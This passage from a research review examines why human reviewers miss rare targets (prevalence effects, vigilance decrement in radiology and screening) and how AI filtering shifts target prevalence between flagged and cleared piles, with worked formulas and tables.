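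### Why an earlier radiology study found little effect

An earlier experiment appeared to show that low prevalence has little effect on radiologists. Gur and colleagues (2003), in *Prevalence Effect in a Laboratory Environment*, varied the share of abnormal cases that radiologists saw and found no significant change in their accuracy. Their measure of accuracy was the area under the receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve, which is the probability that a reader finds a randomly chosen abnormal case more suspicious than a randomly chosen normal one. A reader who guesses scores 50%.

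By design, this measure does not depend on where the reader draws the line between normal and abnormal. A radiologist could become reluctant to report anything and still rank every case in the same order, so the area under the curve would stay the same while the miss rate rose. For example, the ideal observer with a d′ of 2.5 has an area of about 96% at every prevalence, even though its miss rate rises steeply as targets become rarer.

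The result from Gur and colleagues is therefore good evidence against the claim that rarity makes radiologists worse at distinguishing abnormal cases from normal ones, but it provides little evidence about whether rarity makes them miss more abnormal cases. The same group reanalysed the data in 2008 and found that the radiologists' confidence ratings had changed with prevalence, which Evans and colleagues describe as consistent with a shift in criterion.

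The two studies also help with different practical questions. A test set with many tumours may work well for a hospital that is choosing between two scanners and needs to know which one makes tumours easier to see. But the hospital cannot simply use the miss rate from that test set to predict how many tumours its radiologists will miss next year.

However, the laboratory evidence on radiologists remains mixed, as Caruso and colleagues acknowledge. Radiologists who rate cases for an experiment don't have to decide whether to recall a patient, so the experiment may leave out part of what changes their criterion in a clinic. Many things besides prevalence influence radiologists' decisions in a clinic, and nobody has yet measured the effect of prevalence alone on those decisions.

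### How long radiologists look

Two studies by Reed and colleagues isolated the effect of expectations by keeping the images the same. Fanshawe (2015) describes and reanalyses them in *An empirical investigation into the role of subjective prior probability*. In each study, 22 radiologists with at least six years of experience examined 30 chest X-rays, half of which were abnormal. The experimenters told them beforehand that 9, 15 or 22 of the 30 were abnormal. The radiologists spent much less time on normal films when they expected few abnormalities.

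| Abnormal films the radiologists expected | Average time on a normal film, one study | Average time on a normal film, the other study |
|---|---|---|
| 9 of 30 (30%) | 10.3 seconds | 8.5 seconds |
| 15 of 30 (50%) | 14.9 seconds | 14.5 seconds |
| 22 of 30 (73%) | 17.1 seconds | 18.3 seconds |

Fanshawe explains these times with a model of a reader who keeps updating the probability that something is there. Suppose that the reader initially thinks an abnormality is present with probability p, and has searched a share s of the film without finding one. If the reader never overlooks an abnormality in the part already searched, the updated probability is:

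p(1−s) / (1−ps)

At a prevalence of 50%, searching half of a film without finding an abnormality reduces the probability that the film is abnormal from one half to one third. Fanshawe assumes that all readers search at a constant speed and stop at the same probability, whatever prevalence they were told to expect. Under these assumptions, the viewing times imply that radiologists stopped when the probability fell to just under 20%. They would have searched about half of each normal film when they expected 30% of films to be abnormal, but nearly all of it when they expected 73%.

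We can test the model by using the times at 30% and 50% to predict the time at 73%. It predicts 17.1 seconds for one study and 17.4 for the other, and the radiologists took 17.1 and 18.3. That is a good fit for such a simple model, though we have only two predictions to judge it by.

But the stopping point of just under 20% cannot apply to screening. When 1% of films are abnormal, the probability of an abnormality is below that level before the reader has looked at anything, so the model would predict that radiologists never look. They do look, so they must demand more certainty before stopping when abnormalities are very rare. The model also assumes that radiologists who spend less time on a film leave parts of it unexamined, when they might instead examine the whole film less carefully. *Using Eye Movements to Understand how Security Screeners Search for Threats* gives some support to the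 model's assumption, because it found that people looked at fewer objects in each bag as targets became rarer.

The size of this effect is surprising, because volunteers in the bag experiments by Ishibashi and colleagues changed their search times only modestly when a cue told them how likely a target was. One difference is that the radiologists saw only 30 films, so they had little experience to weigh against what they had been told. Another is that the cue in the bag experiments came before each trial, while the announcement to the radiologists applied to the whole set of films, so they could settle into one way of working.

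These times come from normal films, which had no abnormalities to miss. They show that experts search for less time when they expect few abnormalities, but not how many more they would have found by searching longer.

### Matching faces to identity documents

The same problem arises outside medicine and baggage screening, in work that involves almost no searching. A guard or bartender checking an identity card has to decide whether the photo shows the person holding it. Nearly all the photos match, so impostors are rare targets.

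Weatherford, Roberson and Erickson (2021), in *When experience does not promote expertise*, tested whether people who check identity cards professionally are better at catching impostors. Their first experiment included 54 people without professional experience and 24 who reported at least a year of checking identity cards. Each participant compared 100 pairs of photographs, with one photograph in each pair shown on a mock-up of a US state's identity card. The photographs in each pair were taken six months to five years apart. Depending on the condition, 10%, 50% or 90% of the pairs showed different people.

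Both professionals and novices accepted a larger share of the false identities when these were rare. The second experiment distinguished bar security workers from people who controlled access to buildings or other places, and the third included detailed questions about training. Neither the kind nor the length of experience or training made a measurable difference.

The experiments show that professionals miss rare targets more conclusively than they show that experience makes no difference. The first experiment had only 24 professionals, about eight in each of three prevalence conditions, which is too few to detect a moderate benefit of experience. The participants did the task online, and the researchers did not ask who employed them. Each person in the rare condition saw only ten impostors. But all three experiments found no difference, which makes a large benefit unlikely.

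Face-matching experiments also help separate the causes of the effect. Weatherford and colleagues note that these experiments have consistently failed to find that people decide too early, and that giving people more time to reconsider does not help. The main cause seems to be a criterion shift. A guard who almost never meets an impostor has good reason to assume that a difference between the card and the face comes from a new haircut or ten years of aging.

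As in other experiments, feedback probably made the effect larger than it would be at a real door. According to *When experience does not promote expertise*, security work cannot provide such feedback, because if somebody already knew whether each card was genuine, a guard would not need to check it.

### What experience changes

Caruso and colleagues' pooled analysis found no significant difference between professionals and novices in how far the criterion shifted. An earlier, smaller meta-analysis by Horowitz reached the same conclusion. Caruso and colleagues also report that in searches for cancerous blood cells, both experts and novices became stricter about rare cells only when they received feedback.

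That last result is hard to reconcile with the mammography study, in which radiologists missed many more cancers at low prevalence even though they did not learn the right answer after every case. Radiologists may not need that feedback because they already know from training and daily work that cancer is rare. Alternatively, differences between the clinic and the laboratory that are unrelated to prevalence may explain the discrepancy. The available evidence is not enough to tell which explanation is right.

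Experience seems to make some professionals more accurate overall. Weatherford and colleagues describe a study of 204 people in which passport officers matched unfamiliar faces better than novices did, although several other studies found no advantage. Better discrimination reduces misses at every prevalence, but people still miss rare targets more often than common ones. The ideal observer's decision rule can illustrate this, with misses and false alarms weighted equally.

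| Discriminability (d′) | Miss rate at 50% prevalence | Miss rate at 1% prevalence |
|---|---|---|
| 2.5 | 11% | 72% |
| 3.5 | 4% | 33% |

The more skilled observer misses fewer than half as many rare targets as the less skilled one. But the more skilled observer's miss rate is about eight times as high at 1% prevalence as at 50%, while the less skilled observer's is between six and seven times as high. An organisation that tests its experts on material where targets are common could therefore see excellent results and still greatly underestimate how many rare targets they miss.

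Radiologists also gain experience unevenly. At the rates reported for North America, a radiologist who reads 5,000 screening mammograms a year will encounter 15 to 20 cancers and fewer than three cases of architectural distortion, the rare marker of cancer that Mitroff and Biggs mention. After ten years, the radiologist will have read 50,000 mammograms and encountered 150 to 200 cancers, but perhaps only two dozen cases of architectural distortion.

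## Do reviewers miss more the longer they work?

People who watch for brief, rare signals usually detect fewer of them as a session goes on. But in the largest study of a real workplace, specialists reading mammograms showed no clear loss of detections. These are very different kinds of work, and reviewing what an AI system passes on can resemble either.

### Mackworth's clock

In 1943 the British Air Force asked Norman Mackworth to find out why its radar operators were missing German submarines. *Understanding vigilance and its decrement* (Hemmerich, Luna and colleagues, 2025) describes how he recreated their working conditions in a laboratory. Observers watched a thin line move around a plain white background in regular steps, like the hand of a clock, and reported the occasional double step. Over the two-hour watch, detections fell steeply in the first half hour and more slowly after that.

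According to Klein and Feltmate, a half-hour break, a phone call, or telling observers how well they were doing could reduce or remove the decline. Urging them to be especially attentive had no effect. The phone call is the most informative of these because it gave observers very little rest. If they had used up something that only rest could restore, a short call should hardly have helped.

Feedback still helps in recent experiments. *Periodic performance feedback and cognitive ability interactively mitigate the vigilance decrement* compares people with and without feedback in an 18-minute task. Discriminability (d′) fell by 1.09 standard deviations without feedback and 0.40 with it. Feedback also limited the shift towards a stricter criterion. This seems to conflict with the pooled prevalence experiments, in which feedback after every trial made people stricter about rare targets. A periodic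 score may work differently, by giving people a reason to keep trying.

### What declines during a long watch?

A fall in detections could mean that observers apply a stricter criterion for reporting a target, that they get worse at telling targets from non-targets (a fall in d′), or that they stop paying attention some of the time. Psychologists have argued about this since 1963, when two teams applied signal detection theory to vigilance. Broadbent and Gregory found a stricter criterion and no fall in d′, but Jane Mackworth and Taylor, whose observers looked for brief pauses in the movement of a clock hand, found that d′ fell.

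Part of the disagreement may come from the event rate, the number of items per minute, targets and non-targets together. In an experiment that Klein and Feltmate recount, Parasuraman played sounds to observers at 15 or 30 per minute. Some observers listened for a tone hidden in a burst of noise, so each sound contained everything they needed to judge it. Others listened for a tone slightly louder than usual, so they had to remember the usual loudness. Hits and false alarms fell over 45 minutes in all four conditions, as they would with a stricter criterion, but d′ fell only when observers had to compare sounds with memory at the faster rate.

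Later evidence suggested that this rule was too narrow. In 1995, See and colleagues pooled 138 experimental conditions from 42 studies and found that d′ declined in the vast majority of the conditions. The event rate still mattered for some tasks. When observers compared simple sights or sounds with a remembered standard, the predicted decline grew from almost nothing at the slowest rates to one standard deviation at the fastest.

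Many of those declines could be measurement errors, because observers in vigilance tasks make very few false alarms. Skinner and Giesbrecht (2025) explain in *Beyond detection rate* that a stricter criterion should reduce both hits and false alarms, while a loss of discriminability should reduce hits and increase false alarms. If there are no false alarms to begin with, they cannot fall, and a stricter criterion looks the same as a loss of discriminability.

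Suppose an observer's true d′ stays at 3.5 while the criterion rises from 0.75 to 1.75. The detection rate falls from 84% to 50%, and the false alarm rate falls from 0.6% to 0.02%. With 100 non-targets in each half of the session, the observer may well make no false alarms in either half. A researcher who replaces both zero rates with the usual 0.5% will calculate that d′ fell from 3.6 to 2.6, although only the criterion changed.

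Thomson and colleagues tried to avoid this problem by provoking more false alarms. They asked people to report words for four-legged animals and included some words for other animals, which were easy to mistake for targets. They compared responses to the targets with responses to these lures and found that the criterion had become stricter but d′ had not fallen. Klein and Feltmate accept that some reported losses of d′ are artefacts, but they think that Thomson and colleagues ignored much of the older evidence and that it is unjustified to conclude that d′ never falls.

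Lapses of attention complicate the measurement further. The person in the face-recognition example had 84% hits, 16% false alarms and a d′ of 2.0. If this person stops attending to a quarter of the items and reports none of them, the rates fall to 63% and 12%. The formulas then give a d′ of 1.5 and a criterion of 0.42, as if the person had become both less able and more cautious, even though nothing has changed on the items that received attention.

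Varying how obvious the targets are can help separate lapses from the other causes. An attentive observer with a strict criterion should still detect the most obvious targets, so missing those suggests lapses. McCarley and Yamani used this approach with 99 young adults in *Psychometric Curves Reveal Three Mechanisms of Vigilance Decrement* (2021) and found evidence for all three causes. A later study led by McCarley, *Deconstructing the Vigilance Decrement* (2026), attributes the decline to changes in criterion, lapses and guessing, with no change in discriminability. Skinner, Cook and colleagues also found no fall in d′ in *Criterion shifts, not declines in sensitivity, characterize the vigilance decrement* (2026).

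The question is still open, because *Target Probability, Response Demands, and the Vigilance Decrement* does report a fall. Its 56 participants watched a stream of images and reported any that stayed on the screen slightly longer than the rest. The images came quickly, and participants had to compare each one with a standard held in memory. Parasuraman expected d′ to decline under these conditions.

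A stricter criterion is therefore the best-supported cause, and the evidence for lapses is growing. A reviewer with a stricter criterion will mostly miss doubtful errors and still catch glaring ones, but a reviewer whose attention has lapsed can miss either kind.

### Rare targets in a long session

Baddeley and Colquhoun (1969), in *Signal Probability and Vigilance*, tested five separate groups for 40 minutes each, with targets making up 2%, 6%, 18%, 24% or 36% of the rows. This is the experiment with rows of disks in which the criterion rose over time, most where targets were rare. Each person saw one row every two seconds, or about 1,200 in total. Only 24 of these were targets in the 2% group, so the estimates of how that group's performance changed within a session are rough.

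One explanation for this pattern is that observers begin by expecting too many targets. As the session goes on, they learn how rare targets are and report fewer, until their reports roughly match the number of targets. Klein and Feltmate describe an analysis of 30 published studies that strongly supported this account. Observers' initial expectations would be further off when targets are very rare, which would explain why the criterion rose most in those groups. If the account is right, part of the vigilance decrement is the low-prevalence effect developing as observers learn how rare targets are.

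A reviewer who starts work behind a new AI filter may go through the same adjustment. Someone used to finding an error in every tenth document might search the first few AI drafts carefully, find nothing, and within the hour require stronger evidence before flagging an error. Learning of this kind cannot explain the whole decrement, though, because a phone call can restore detection without changing what the reviewer has learned about how rare targets are.

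### Boredom, depleted resources and wandering attention

Theories of why people's performance declines fall into three broad groups, which Hemmerich and colleagues review.

- **Depleted resources.** Continuous monitoring is demanding and uses up a limited mental capacity faster than people can restore it. In support of this, several experiments found steeper declines in harder tasks and in people short of sleep.
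- **Underload and boredom.** The work is too monotonous to hold anyone's interest, so people carry on without thinking about it. Some experiments found that people did better when the task was more varied or when they had a second task to do.
- **Wandering attention.** People's capacity stays the same, but they gradually lose control over where it goes, and more of it goes to unrelated thoughts. A related theory treats this as a choice, in which people keep weighing the task against other things they could be thinking about.

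The first two theories make opposite predictions about harder work, and experiments support each. Both could be right if people do best at a moderate level of difficulty. One experiment found a decline with easy and hard tasks but not with an intermediate one, though a later attempt did not reproduce the result.

Recent work attributes the decline in vigilance more to motivation and wandering attention than to simple exhaustion. Lupiáñez, Luna and Smilek (2026), in *Advances in vigilance research*, summarise experiments in which people who were more motivated or interested showed smaller declines and less mind wandering, but conclude that no single theory explains all the evidence.

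The psychologist P. A. Hancock goes further, arguing that the decrement is largely a product of the laboratory, where an experimenter forces people to watch something they have no reason to care about. Hemmerich and colleagues reply that drivers supervising automated cars also get worse at detecting critical events over time. That is a reasonable objection to the strongest version of Hancock's claim, but it doesn't establish how well laboratory results apply to skilled professionals doing work that matters.

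### A trial with 1.2 million women

CO-OPS, a randomised trial in the English breast screening programme, is the strongest test of that question. Two specialists read every woman's mammograms, and each decides whether to recall her for further tests. If they disagree, a third reader or a group makes the final decision. *Effect of Using the Same vs Different Order for Second Readings* (Taylor-Phillips, Wallis and colleagues, 2016) reports results for 1,194,147 women at 46 centres. The 360 readers worked through 37,688 batches, with a median of 35 women in each.

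When both readers go through a batch in the same order, they both reach the last women when they have been working longest. If vigilance falls during a batch, reversing the order for the second reader should help, because a cancer near the end of one reader's sequence will be near the start of the other's. The trial software randomly assigned each batch to be read in the same order or in opposite orders.

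| | Opposite orders | Same order |
|---|---|---|
| Women with a cancer detected | 0.88% | 0.87% |
| Women recalled for tests | 4.14% | 4.17% |
| Cases on which the readers disagreed | 3.43% | 3.48% |

None of these differences was statistically significant. Earlier records had suggested that reading in opposite orders might find one extra cancer per 2,000 women, or 0.05 percentage points. The trial was large enough to just exclude a benefit of that size, since the 95% confidence interval for the difference in detection runs from −0.02 to 0.04 percentage points.

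The researchers also examined how the first reader's decisions changed over a batch. The odds of detecting a cancer were almost the same for the 40th woman as for the first (odds ratio 0.987, confidence interval 0.929 to 1.048), but the share of women recalled fell from 6.4% to 4.6%. Readers became more reluctant to recall anyone, as expected from a criterion shift, but they did not seem to miss more cancers as a result.

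The second reader could often look up the first reader's decision, which might have hidden any benefit of the second reader being fresh. Only 16 of the 46 centres had systems that hid this decision, but those centres examined 366,824 women, and their detection rates were also 0.88% and 0.87%. Access to the first decision is therefore unlikely to explain the result, and it could not have affected the first readers.

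The short batches are a more serious limitation. A batch of 40 takes 20 to 30 minutes, while the decline in laboratory tasks usually takes 25 to 35 minutes to develop fully. Many readers would have finished a batch before the full effect could appear.

### What happened in longer sessions

Readers often examined several batches without stopping, so the same data could be used to study longer sessions. In *Fatigue and vigilance in medical experts detecting breast cancer*, Taylor-Phillips, Jenkinson and colleagues (2024) tracked performance over as many as 200 women since the reader's last break of at least 20 minutes. Most readers took more than two hours to examine that many, far longer than the 30-minute limit Mackworth had recommended for watches. The researchers also counted cancers found through symptoms within three years of screening, so they could include many that both readers had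 missed.

Between the start of a session and the 200th woman, readers' average time per woman fell from 74 seconds to 55, and their recall rate fell from 4.7% to 3.2%. The researchers found no significant change in the share of cancers detected. They propose extending Wolfe and Van Wert's two-threshold model, which explains the effect of prevalence, to time on task. In the extended model, readers gradually search each image for less time and demand more evidence before reporting a cancer.

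These results rule out a large decline but not a small one. The odds ratio for detecting a cancer was 0.998 for every five additional women, with a confidence interval from 0.994 to 1.0008. Over 195 women, this compounds to a fall of about 7% in the odds of detection, with an interval from a fall of about 20% to a rise of 3%.

Signal detection theory also predicts a small drop in cancer detection. In the first session of the day, readers wrongly recalled 4.7% of healthy women among the first 30 cases and 3.5% after the 90th. If d′ stayed the same, a reader who detected 80% of cancers in the first 30 cases would detect about 76% after the 90th. A drop of that size would be easy to miss even in this much data.

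*Does it matter for the radiologists' performance* (Backmann, Larsen and colleagues, 2021) analysed 2.9 million readings by 148 Norwegian radiologists and found a small loss in performance.

| Position in the session | Cancers detected | Women without cancer flagged | Median reading time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10th | 88.6% | 5.4% | 35 seconds |
| 60th | 87.7% | 4.9% | 27 seconds |
| 150th | 85.9% | 4.3% | 23 seconds |

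The absolute detection rates in this table are too high because they leave out cancers that neither radiologist flagged. Cancers were about twice as common among the first three women in a session, probably because colleagues had sometimes pointed out suspicious cases, so the researchers excluded those positions from their main analysis. Because the study was observational, early and late cases could still differ in other ways.

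The English and Norwegian studies agree more than their conclusions suggest. Between the 10th and 200th positions, the number of cancers that Norwegian radiologists detected per 1,000 readings fell by about 10%, well within the range compatible with the English data. In both countries, readers became quicker and stricter about whom they sent for further tests. In mammography, long sessions probably cause readers to miss few additional cancers and spare many healthy women unnecessary tests.

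Breaks partly reversed the change. Readers in England recalled about 5% of women when they started a session after at least eight hours without reading, and 4.7% after a break of 20 minutes or more. Experienced readers know how rare cancer is and do not forget it overnight, so something other than learning the true rate must make their criterion stricter during a session.

### Why mammography may be unusual

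A reader whose mind has wandered can look at a mammogram again, but Mackworth's participants could not look again at a double step of the clock hand. Donald Broadbent concluded in 1971 that detections do not decline when targets stay in view. Unlike Mackworth's participants, mammography readers can also decide how long to spend on each woman's images and when to take a break.

Control over the pace seems to matter in baggage screening too. Taylor-Phillips and colleagues describe a study of 22 airport screeners who controlled the timing of the images. Their performance showed little sign of decline when bags arrived at a low or medium rate, but it did decline when the rate was high. Control over timing is of limited use to screeners when passengers are waiting in a queue.

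The English readers were also specialists under close supervision. Each must read at least 5,000 cases a year and take an annual test, and each month their centres review cancers that emerged between screenings. The readers know that a missed cancer can be fatal and that someone may later trace the miss to them. Few people who check AI-written summaries work under similar conditions.

Results from other kinds of scan are less reassuring. *Retrospective Review of the Drop in Observer Detection Performance Over Time* (Taylor-Phillips, Elze and colleagues, 2014) reanalysed six experiments whose test sets contained many abnormal cases. According to Backmann and colleagues, detection rates fell over sets of 60 to 100 X-rays or CT scans, but not over sets of 27 to 50 mammograms. In *Optimising the diagnostic accuracy of First post-contrAst SubtracTed breast MRI*, overall accuracy tended to worsen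 when readers examined more than 50 scans in one batch. Each of those MRI scans contains more images than a mammogram, which may tire readers sooner. Both sets of results come from study conditions, where missing an abnormality does not harm a patient.

### People who supervise automated systems

Researchers have spent decades studying people who supervise automated systems, including in aviation and driving. Hemmerich and colleagues note that studies of automated driving consistently show a decline over time. *Distinct oculomotor signatures for task disengagement and reduction in vigilance* (Ficarella, Maille and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment in which people approved or rejected a system's decisions one at a time, which drivers do not do. Twelve volunteers supervised a simulated autopilot for about 90 minutes. Whenever it made a large change to the aircraft's speed, altitude, heading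 or flaps, they had three seconds to notice the change and then judged whether it followed a rule. The changes came between 8 and 92 seconds apart.

Volunteers judged about 90% of the changes correctly, and their accuracy did not decline over the session. They blinked more often and for longer as time went on, which suggests they were becoming less alert. They also responded more slowly after a long wait than after a short one, regardless of how far into the session they were.

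The steady accuracy is weaker evidence than it seems because the researchers excluded changes that supervisors did not respond to, which they put at about 10% of the total. A vigilance experiment should count these misses, and the accuracy figures cannot show whether they became more common. The sample was also small, and a break halfway through may have restored some alertness.

Research on AI agents points to a different pattern, in which caution fades with each correct piece of work. *Looks Fine to Me* (2026) studied people overseeing an agent whose work sometimes contained a hidden defect. They resolved 12 of 24 defects that came directly after a visible failure, but only 1 of 11 when one correct task came in between. The numbers are too small for a firm conclusion, and the study did not measure time on task. But if a single good result relaxes people, a reviewer could lose most of the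 benefit of a warning within minutes, long before fatigue matters.

Designers of AI systems sometimes assume a pattern of decline in reviewers' performance without measuring it. *Fatigue-Aware Learning to Defer via Constrained Optimisation* (2026) proposes a way to divide cases between an AI system and a human expert that accounts for the expert's fatigue. Its tests use simulated experts, whose accuracy rises during a warm-up period and then falls along a smooth curve as they handle more cases. A system built on that curve might take mammograms away from readers just as they were becoming faster and making fewer false alarms.

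### Which kind of work does an AI-filtered queue resemble?

The following comparison is an inference from the features that seemed to matter in the research above, not a measured result.

| Feature of the work | More like Mackworth's clock | More like CO-OPS |
|---|---|---|
| Time available for each item | A person watches an AI agent act in real time | Scans, drafts or emails wait until the reviewer decides |
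| Control over the pace | The system or a quota sets it | The reviewer chooses when to move on and when to rest |
| How often the reviewer intervenes | Hardly ever | Once or twice in a batch of 35 |
| After a miss | Nobody finds out | An audit may trace it to the reviewer |

A hospital that uses AI to sort scans probably keeps most of the features in the right-hand column. Confirmation review is harder to classify. An AI-written report stays on the screen, as a mammogram does, but its reviewer may approve hundreds in a row and never learn of a mistake. Someone who approves a coding agent's commands can in principle take as long as they need, but the agent stops working until they answer, which pressures them to hurry.

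How the reviewer checks each item could also matter. Comparing a summary with the original document side by side resembles Parasuraman's easier condition, in which each sound contained all the necessary information. Judging from memory whether a summary sounds right is closer to the condition in which d′ fell, particularly if the summaries arrive quickly.

Even where the work resembles CO-OPS, a stricter criterion may lead to more misses than it did in mammography. At the start of a batch, the English readers recalled about seven women for every one who had a detectable cancer. Most of those women were healthy, so the readers could stop recalling many doubtful cases without missing many more cancers. A reviewer who starts by flagging only errors that seem certain has far fewer false alarms to give up, so becoming stricter would mostly mean missing more real errors.

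## Does an AI filter make targets rarer or more common in what people see?

Any filter that works better than chance makes targets more common in the flagged pile and rarer in the cleared pile, so the answer depends on which pile the person reads. The size of the change depends on the prevalence before filtering (p), the AI's detection rate (D) and its false alarm rate (F):

prevalence in the flagged pile = pD / [pD + (1−p)F]

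prevalence in the cleared pile = p(1−D) / [p(1−D) + (1−p)(1−F)]

The numerator of each formula is the share of all items that are both targets and in that pile, and the denominator is the share of all items that are in that pile. Suppose an AI system sorts 10,000 items, 100 of which are targets, and it catches 90% of the targets and wrongly flags 10% of the clean items.

| | Targets | Clean items | Total | Prevalence |
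|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before filtering | 100 | 9,900 | 10,000 | 1% |
| Flagged pile | 90 | 990 | 1,080 | 8.3% |
| Cleared pile | 10 | 8,910 | 8,920 | 0.11% |

Filtering multiplies the odds that an item is a target by D/F in the flagged pile and by (1−D)/(1−F) in the cleared pile. Here those factors are 9 and 1/9, so odds of 1 to 99 become 1 to 11 in the flagged pile and 1 to 891 in the cleared pile. A more accurate AI makes the difference between the piles larger. If it caught 99% of targets and wrongly flagged 1% of clean items, half of the flagged pile would be targets, compared with about one item in 9,800 in the cleared pile.

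### How common are targets in real flagged piles?

Targets can still be very rare in a flagged pile if they were rare enough to begin with. *The Exclusion Ratchet* (2026) credits the computer scientist Stefan Axelsson with showing this for software that detects intruders on computer networks. It also cites measurements from a security operations centre that received between 24,000 and 134,000 alerts a day, of which 0.01%, or roughly 2 to 13 a day, were true attacks. That prevalence is about a tenth of the prevalence in the cleared pile above. Another 27% of the alerts were failed attacks, so targets would be common for an analyst who had to report those too.

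Money-laundering alerts have a similar problem. Industry estimates cited in *Hybrid Quantum Algorithms for Trade Surveillance Analytics* (2026) suggest that over 95% of them are false. In the paper's own test, a model caught 60% of suspicious accounts and wrongly flagged 15% of benign ones. Half of its flags were correct, but 20% of the accounts in the synthetic test data were suspicious. At a prevalence of 1%, the formula implies that less than 4% of the model's flags would be correct.

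Other filters make targets much more common in what people see. *Detection, Attribution, Narration* (2026) reports a month's use of an AI pipeline that looks for money mules, people whose accounts criminals use to move stolen money. Of its alerts, 89% proved genuine, compared with 61% under the older rules, so innocent customers were the rare cases. Volunteers made more false alarms when nearly every bag in an experiment held a target, so these analysts may be more likely to wrongly confirm a suspicion than to miss a mule. The 89% figure doesn't measure how many mules the pipeline failed to flag.

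Content moderation falls between these extremes. In *Supporting Human Raters with the Detection of Harmful Content*, Thomas, Kelley and colleagues (2024) tested a language model on a Google queue of user-reported comments and other content. About 90% of the reports were mistaken. The researchers estimated that the model could remove 41.5% of the queue while passing 95.1% of the real violations to human raters. Out of 1,000 reports, raters would read 585, including about 95 violations, so prevalence would rise from 10% to 16%. The 415 removed items would include about five violations, a prevalence of 1.2%.

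Designers can make a filter miss fewer targets, but only by sending reviewers more clean items. *AI-Driven Security Alert Screening and Alert Fatigue Mitigation in Security Operations Centers* (2026) defines the goal of alert filtering as suppressing as few malicious alerts as possible while removing a minimum share of all alerts. The number of extra clean items depends on the kind of target. In a balanced test set, Thomas and colleagues found that passing on 99% of violent extremism instead of 95% reduced the share of clean comments the filter removed from 86% to 55%. For election misinformation, that share fell only from 99% to 98%.

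### Miss rates and escaped errors

A person's miss rate can rise while the number of escaped errors falls, as with the AI drafts in the earlier example. The comparison below uses invented miss rates that are higher where targets are rarer. Each rate covers only the targets in the pile the person reads.

| What the person reads | Items | Person's miss rate | Targets the person finds | Targets that escape |
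|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everything, without AI | 10,000 | 30% | 70 | 30 |
| Flagged pile only | 1,080 | 15% | 76 or 77 | About 24 |
| Cleared pile only | 8,920 | 50% | 5 | 5 |

When the person reads only the flagged pile, nobody sees ten of the 24 escaped targets because the AI cleared them. When the person reads only the cleared pile, the system blocks or removes everything it flags without human review. Of the three arrangements, this one gives the person the highest miss rate but lets the fewest targets escape.

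The difference arises because the AI and the person must both catch a target when the person reads the flagged pile, while either can catch it when the person reads the cleared pile. If m is the person's miss rate, the share of targets that escape is 1 − D(1−m) with the flagged pile and (1−D)m with the cleared pile. *Beyond single-channel agentic benchmarking* (2026) claims that a workflow of people and AI fails only when both miss the same hazard. That is true when the person reads the cleared pile, but not when the person reads the flagged pile.

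A person who reads only the flagged pile therefore cannot reduce the number of escaped targets below ten. If they miss more than 22% of the flagged targets, more targets escape than if they had worked alone and read everything. They help by clearing clean items that were flagged. In a simulation in *Toward Responsible AI-Augmented Cyber Defense* (2026), adding enough analysts to check every alert, instead of about one in eight, reduced the false alarm rate from 12.6% to 0.7%. It also reduced detection from 97% to 89%, because the simulated analysts wrongly dismissed a tenth of the real attacks they reviewed.

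An AI filter can screen out more targets than human reviewers wrongly dismiss. *HateDay* (2024) estimated how much hate speech on Twitter moderators could catch by reviewing what publicly available AI models flagged. If they reviewed 1% of a day's tweets, even moderators who made no mistakes would catch only 20% to 40% of the hate speech in most languages and countries. To catch more than 80%, they would have to review at least 10% of all tweets.

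The problem for a person who reads the cleared pile is that there is very little left to find. *The Enforcement and Feasibility of Hate Speech Moderation* (2026) assumes that a moderator can judge 100 short posts an hour. At that speed, the flagged pile takes 11 hours and yields about seven targets an hour, while the cleared pile takes 89 hours and yields one target every 18 hours. The person now catches only five targets that would otherwise escape, down from 70, and an employer could reasonably ask whether that justifies more than two weeks of work.

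Few targets escape, but the system also wrongly removes 990 clean items, 11 for every real target it catches. In an email filter, these would be genuine messages that never arrived. Few organisations would tolerate that, so an AI that acts without human approval usually has to flag far fewer items. Suppose it wrongly flags 0.1% of clean items and catches 70% of targets. It then removes about ten clean items and leaves 30 targets in the cleared pile, a prevalence of 0.3%. If the person still misses half of those targets, 15 escape.

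A person could also read both piles. With the same miss rates, they would miss about 14 targets in the flagged pile and five in the cleared pile. More targets are missed this way than when the system acts on its own flags, because the person overrules some correct ones. *Reducing SNAP Payment Errors at Lower Cost With AI* (2026) simulated a similar arrangement for a US food-benefit programme, in which reviewers checked flagged cases and some unflagged cases also went through ordinary review. Reviewers' failures to correct flagged errors did more harm than the AI's failures to flag errors. An unflagged case could still go to ordinary review, but a flagged case got no second check.

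### When the AI and the person miss the same targets

The 50% miss rate in the cleared pile could come from the targets' rarity or from their difficulty. If the AI catches the easy targets, the person is left with the hard ones. To see how much difficulty matters, suppose that 80 of the 100 targets are easy and 20 are hard, and ignore the low-prevalence effect, so that the person's miss rate for each kind is the same in every pile.

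| | Easy targets | Hard targets | All targets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Present | 80 | 20 | 100 |
| Missed by the AI | 2 | 8 | 10 |
| Missed by a person who reads everything | 12 (15%) | 18 (90%) | 30 (30%) |
| Missed by both | 0.3 | 7.2 | 7.5 |

If the AI's errors were unrelated to the person's, the person would miss 30% of the ten targets in the cleared pile, and three would escape. Instead they miss 75%, and between seven and eight escape. The general formula, where a and b are the miss rates of the AI and the person and r is the correlation between their misses, is:

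share of targets missed by both = ab + r√[a(1−a)b(1−b)]

In this example, an r of only 0.33 multiplies the number of joint misses by 2.5. A modest correlation has a large effect when both miss rates are low, because so few joint misses are expected by chance.

Shared difficulty has the opposite effect when the reviewer reads only the flagged pile. The AI has already missed many of the hard targets, so the reviewer misses 25% of the flagged ones instead of 30%. Together they miss about 33 targets, compared with 37 if their errors were unrelated. The reviewer's miss rate looks better, even though the reviewer is no better at finding easy or hard targets.

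Well before modern AI, *Human-machine diversity in the use of computerised advisory systems* (Strigini, Povyakalo and Alberdi, 2003) focused on correlated errors in its model of cancer detection by a person with a computer-based tool. The evidence from mammography is still mixed. *Complementary Vulnerabilities* (2026) cites research showing that lesions that are difficult for radiologists are also difficult for AI. But *An Exploration of Discrepant Recalls Between AI and Human Readers* examined 26 cancers on which AI and human readers had disagreed, and found that those the AI missed had a median size of 9 mm, compared with 21 mm for those the people missed, which suggests that the two have partly different weaknesses. Because the study included only cancers that one detected and the other missed, it cannot show how often both fail.

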